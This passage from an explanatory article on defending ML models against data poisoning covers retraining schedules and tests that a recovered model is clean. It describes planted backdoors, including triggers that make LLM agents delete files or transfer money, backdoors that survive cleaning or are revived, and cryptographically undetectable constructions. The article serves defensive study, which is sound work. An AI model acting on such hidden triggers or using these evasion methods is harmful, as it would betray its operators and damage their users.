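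Fixed schedules therefore have some support even without an attacker, and poisoning probably strengthens the case for them. A backdoor leaves the error rate almost unchanged, so neither reactive rule would trigger retraining. An attacker could also raise the error rate to use up the operator's budgeted retrainings, then plant a backdoor once none were left.

However, Dasari found that when the model also learned from every new example, retraining made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Dasari therefore advises operators to work on continuous learning before trying to improve their retraining rules. This is sensible advice for drift, at least for simple models that receive correct labels immediately. But a model that learns from every example also learns from the poisoned ones, so an operator who follows this advice still needs a recovery schedule.

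In one of the study's settings, the schedule called for retraining every 500 steps, but training and deploying a new model took 520. The system couldn't start a new retraining until the last one had finished, so it skipped every other one. Likewise, an operator who needs six weeks to search the data, retrain the model and test the result can't recover every 40 days. The old model also stays in service during those six weeks, and any poison in it remains active.

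Other researchers replace the fixed schedule with a decision rule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which action works best in each situation. When the correct labels arrived late, the bandit outperformed several common rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. This is compatible with Dasari's results, because Dasari tested much simpler reactive rules that received labels immediately.

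*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) argues that retraining on a fixed schedule can be wasteful when too early and harmful when too late. Its method keeps a second model, called a shadow, alongside the deployed one. The operator uses the gap between them, called "learning debt", to help decide whether an update is worth its cost.

Both methods address changing data, and poison could skew either one. If the shadow model learns from poisoned headlines, it moves away from the deployed model and the debt grows. An operator following the rule would then update the model when they should keep the old one. A large gap could still be a useful warning if the operator checked the new data before deciding what caused it.

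It therefore makes sense to schedule updates and recoveries separately. The news site could keep updating its classifier every month, because the news changes quickly, and base its recovery interval on the cost of a recovery, the likely loss and the estimated attack rate.

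## Testing whether the recovered model is clean

After each recovery, the operator must decide whether to deploy the recovered model. Each test can miss a poisoned model that another would catch, so it makes sense to run several, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

### Accuracy on trusted data

The easiest test is to measure clean accuracy on examples the operator trusts, such as headlines the site's editors have categorised themselves. This catches poison that makes the model worse at everything, as well as damage from the recovery itself, since many cleaning methods lower accuracy by a few points. Examples set aside from the incoming data are less useful because they may contain the same poison.

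Detecting a small loss of accuracy takes many test examples. The news site's classifier gets about 54% of headlines right, so a test on 1,000 headlines has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The 20 misfiled recall headlines in the first section lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and measuring accuracy to within 0.7 points would take about 19,000 headlines. Comparing two models on the same headlines takes fewer headlines than that.

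Even a very precise measurement of a model's accuracy on ordinary images is no evidence against a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored classifier of blood cells, both 98% accurate on ordinary images. When the trigger was added to the images, the backdoored classifier mistook one type of cell for another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for the clean one.

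### Known triggers

If an investigation has uncovered a trigger, the operator can add it to ordinary inputs and count how often the model does what the attacker wants. The operator should run the same test on a clean model for comparison, because even a clean model will give the attacker's answer some of the time.

The test should look for any unwanted behaviour, because cleaning can change what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents built on the language model Qwen3-8B. A trigger, such as the place name Reykjavik, made the agent delete files or transfer money. They then tried a defence for operators who don't know the trigger. The operator plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to stop responding to it, hoping this also removes the first.

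Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor survived fully (15) or partly (10), or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action (19). These three figures are probably percentages, since they and the 56% add up to 100. A tester who looked only for the original action could have passed the models whose trigger set off the second action. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases.

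Passing a test on one trigger is only weak evidence that a model has no other backdoors. In models with several backdoors, Huang and colleagues removed one whose trigger they knew and checked the rest. The success rate fell below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors, but eight survived. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a similar defence on a model that finds documents for a search agent. The trigger that the defence planted worked 100% of the time after the first step and 0% after the second, but the original backdoor persisted.

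### Comparison with a trusted model

The operator can also run the recovered model and a trusted one on the same inputs and examine where their outputs differ. The trusted model could be a restore point from before the attack or a model retrained on trusted data. If the differences cluster around one phrase or one contributor, poison is a likely cause.

Two models trained without poisoning also disagree sometimes. To find out how often, the operator can train two trusted models with different seeds and compare them. An old restore point will disagree more because the news has changed since it was saved.

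The comparison fails if both models contain the same poison. It can also miss a backdoor if the trigger is rare. If one headline in 100,000 contains the trigger, a month's 2,700 headlines have less than a 3% chance of including it.

### Searches for unknown triggers

Neural Cleanse and TABOR, the two detectors that Li and colleagues tested, try to reconstruct a trigger from the model alone. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes the model assign nearly every image to that class. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others probably has a backdoor. The detectors express this difference as an anomaly index and raise an alarm when the index is above 2.

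These detectors missed most of the backdoors after clean fine-tuning had made the triggers less reliable (see the first section). For example, the average Neural Cleanse index for models with a BadNets backdoor fell from 3.13 before fine-tuning to 1.00 after a single update.

An obvious remedy is to look for triggers that work less often than the 99% these detectors normally assume. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 models before any fine-tuning, with these average anomaly indexes:

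| Detector | Assumed attack success rate | Clean | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 99% | 1.52 | 3.13 | 3.35 | 2.44 |
| Neural Cleanse | 75% | 1.26 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
| Neural Cleanse | 50% | 2.27 | 3.23 | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| Neural Cleanse | 25% | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| TABOR | 99% | 1.84 | 2.12 | 3.11 | 2.01 |
| TABOR | 75% | 1.90 | 2.89 | 2.46 | 1.86 |
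| TABOR | 50% | 1.34 | 2.06 | 3.02 | 1.52 |
| TABOR | 25% | 3.31 | 2.41 | 2.01 | 1.51 |

At 50%, Neural Cleanse gave clean models an average index of 2.27, above both the alarm threshold and its score for models with a Blend backdoor. At 25%, TABOR gave clean models 3.31, higher than its score for any of the backdoored models. No alarm threshold separates the clean models from the backdoored ones at those settings. One likely reason is that even in a clean model, a small change can push a quarter or half of all images into some class.

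At 75%, both detectors missed only WaNet and raised no false alarm on average, so a modest reduction may be reasonable. But each figure is an average over about five models, and the table doesn't show whether the lower settings would have caught the fine-tuned backdoors.

An operator who recovers a model every quarter could run a detector each time as an extra check. An alarm would be a good reason to investigate, but not getting one is weak evidence that the model is clean, especially after fine-tuning.

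### Training a copy a little further

As described earlier, a small amount of new poison can bring back a backdoor that cleaning has suppressed. An operator can turn this into a relapse test:

1. Copy the recovered model, keeping the copy out of service.
2. Train the copy briefly on trusted data with a few known poisoned examples mixed in.
3. Measure the attack success rate on new inputs that contain the trigger.
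4. Repeat the procedure on a model that never had the backdoor, and compare the results.

The fourth step is needed because any model may learn a backdoor if it sees enough poison. A recovered model that learns the backdoor much faster than the clean model probably still contains part of the old one.

All five existing cleaning methods that Min and colleagues tested in 2024 failed this test. For ANP, which prunes neurons, the average attack success rate returned to about 82%. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the rate stayed at about 2% for models fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and reached about 5% for the group's new method, path-aware minimization (PAM).

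Two later papers also found that backdoors can return after cleaning. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested image classifiers and found that every existing method except PAM failed to prevent a relapse. PAM resisted some attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, but was unreliable against three others. The paper's own method kept the average attack success rate to 12.48%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested a model that answers in text about images. After cleaning by two pruning methods, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. After cleaning by the paper's own method, the backdoor returned much more slowly. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been poisoned, so some of the apparent relapse may have been the model learning the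 backdoor anew.

If the operator still has the poisoned model, a related test needs no training. Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned and cleaned models:

w = (1 − t) · w_poisoned + t · w_cleaned

For models cleaned by the usual methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the poisoned model made up more than half of the mixture. For models fine-tuned on the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until the poisoned model made up more than 80%. The usual methods seem to stop as soon as the backdoor stops working, which leaves the cleaned model fairly close to the poisoned one.

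Leftover traces can be dangerous even if nobody trains the model again. Min and colleagues also designed small changes to images that made the old trigger work again, raising attack success by about 66 percentage points on average. Designing these changes required a copy of the cleaned model, and changes designed for a model cleaned by a different method worked 32.1% of the time. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also describes ways to revive dormant backdoors by changing only the input, but these attacks worked less well when the defender added noise to each query.

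The relapse test works only for a known trigger because it requires examples of the poison. Operators who have never noticed an attack won't have any. If a model keeps learning, its operator should also repeat the known-trigger test after the next update, because that update may introduce more poison.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests may not solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker in these proofs is the company that trains the model. It keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

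Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier and treats part of every input as a possible signature. The classifier gives the trainer's chosen answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, somebody who inspected the weights might notice the signature checker.

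The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of

w₁ · cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ · cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors g₁ to gₘ at random and then learns the weights w₁ to wₘ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the vectors from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the key added can subtract one from the other to get the key.

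Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. An operator would probably notice that such a model couldn't learn, so this method better suits a model that nobody plans to update. They leave open whether their second kind of backdoor could survive fine-tuning.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the second construction gives the backdoor's owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model. Their own construction works in deep networks and lets the trainer make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a test with unlimited computing power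 could barely tell them apart. The construction requires a fixed, random first layer that greatly compresses the input, and later layers that neither amplify nor shrink differences too much.

These attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training, but somebody submitting headlines to a news site controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data are probably detectable. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related result for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If such training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it as well as the model does.

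In experiments with four language models, Kaneko found the same pattern. The attacker's and defender's success rose together as they received more examples of a simple secret rule, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs designed to plant a different trigger. It also doesn't help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists.

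For scheduled recovery, undetectable backdoors are therefore mainly a risk in models that somebody else trained. If an operator reloads or fine-tunes the same downloaded model every quarter, the backdoor could remain forever and the model could pass every test. Training a new model with random numbers that the operator generates would avoid this particular attack, but could be far too expensive for a large language model.

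### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A scheduled recovery doesn't need to detect a backdoor if it can remove one without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some kinds of function. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The methods only query the suspect model and never inspect its weights.

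The simplest method works when the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. Suppose a model uses numerical features of a headline to predict how many seconds readers will spend on the story. An attacker has made it answer 500 for one headline, when the correct answer is 60. The operator queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that headline. If the points are one and two units away in the same direction and the answers are 56 and 52, extrapolating back to the headline gives 60. The operator repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results, without using the model's answer for the headline itself.

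This works because the method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs without making the model inaccurate in general. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, and the operator needs no new training data. A similar method works for polynomials.

However, the suspect model must already be very accurate. With n features, the basic proof guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on most inputs. For a model with 768 features, guaranteeing an error of at most one second requires predictions accurate to about 1/15,000 of a second. Goldwasser and colleagues relax this requirement for data with harmless random noise, but it still becomes stricter as the number of features grows.

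Another method produces a whole clean model. It applies when each input is a list of uniformly random yes-or-no values and the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of simple patterns, none with a very small weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. The operator queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, discards its weights and estimates new ones from trusted data. The suspect model's average squared error must be at most (τ/6)², where τ is the smallest weight in the sum that approximates the correct answer. At that accuracy, the queries reveal every important pattern, so the operator recovers essentially the same clean model whether or not there was a backdoor.

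The operator can check the suspect model's accuracy with trusted examples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the structure these methods require. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, without some assumption about the data, removal of this kind can't be substantially more efficient than learning from scratch. Where the assumptions hold, the operator could run these methods at every scheduled recovery without waiting for an alarm. The assumptions don't hold for the news site, whose classifier is only 54% accurate, so retraining the classifier from a trusted starting point is a better option.

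### How many trials are enough

For a known trigger, the operator can set a numerical standard for accepting the recovered model. If the attack works with probability p on each trial, the chance that it fails m times in a row is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m

If no attack succeeds in m independent trials, the attack success rate is below about 3/m at 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows how much an attacker could achieve at that rate by trying repeatedly.

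| Trials with no success | Upper limit on attack success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The operator should first choose the highest acceptable attack success rate, then run at least 3 divided by that rate in trials, so a maximum of 0.1% requires 3,000 trials. If the attack succeeds in one of m trials, the upper limit on its success rate rises from about 3/m to about 4.7/m. Running more trials until the model passes would make the stated confidence too high, unless the operator planned for this in advance.

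The trials also have to be independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Running the same headline through a classifier 3,000 times counts as one trial, because the answer is the same each time. On the news site, each trial should use a different headline, chosen so that a clean model doesn't place it in the attacker's chosen category when the trigger is present. Otherwise, the test would count headlines that belong in that category anyway.

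Testing several triggers requires more trials of each. For 95% confidence about 20 triggers at once, the limit for each is about 6/m, which doubles the number of trials required to reach the same limit. The limit applies only to the triggers tested, and only until the model's next update.
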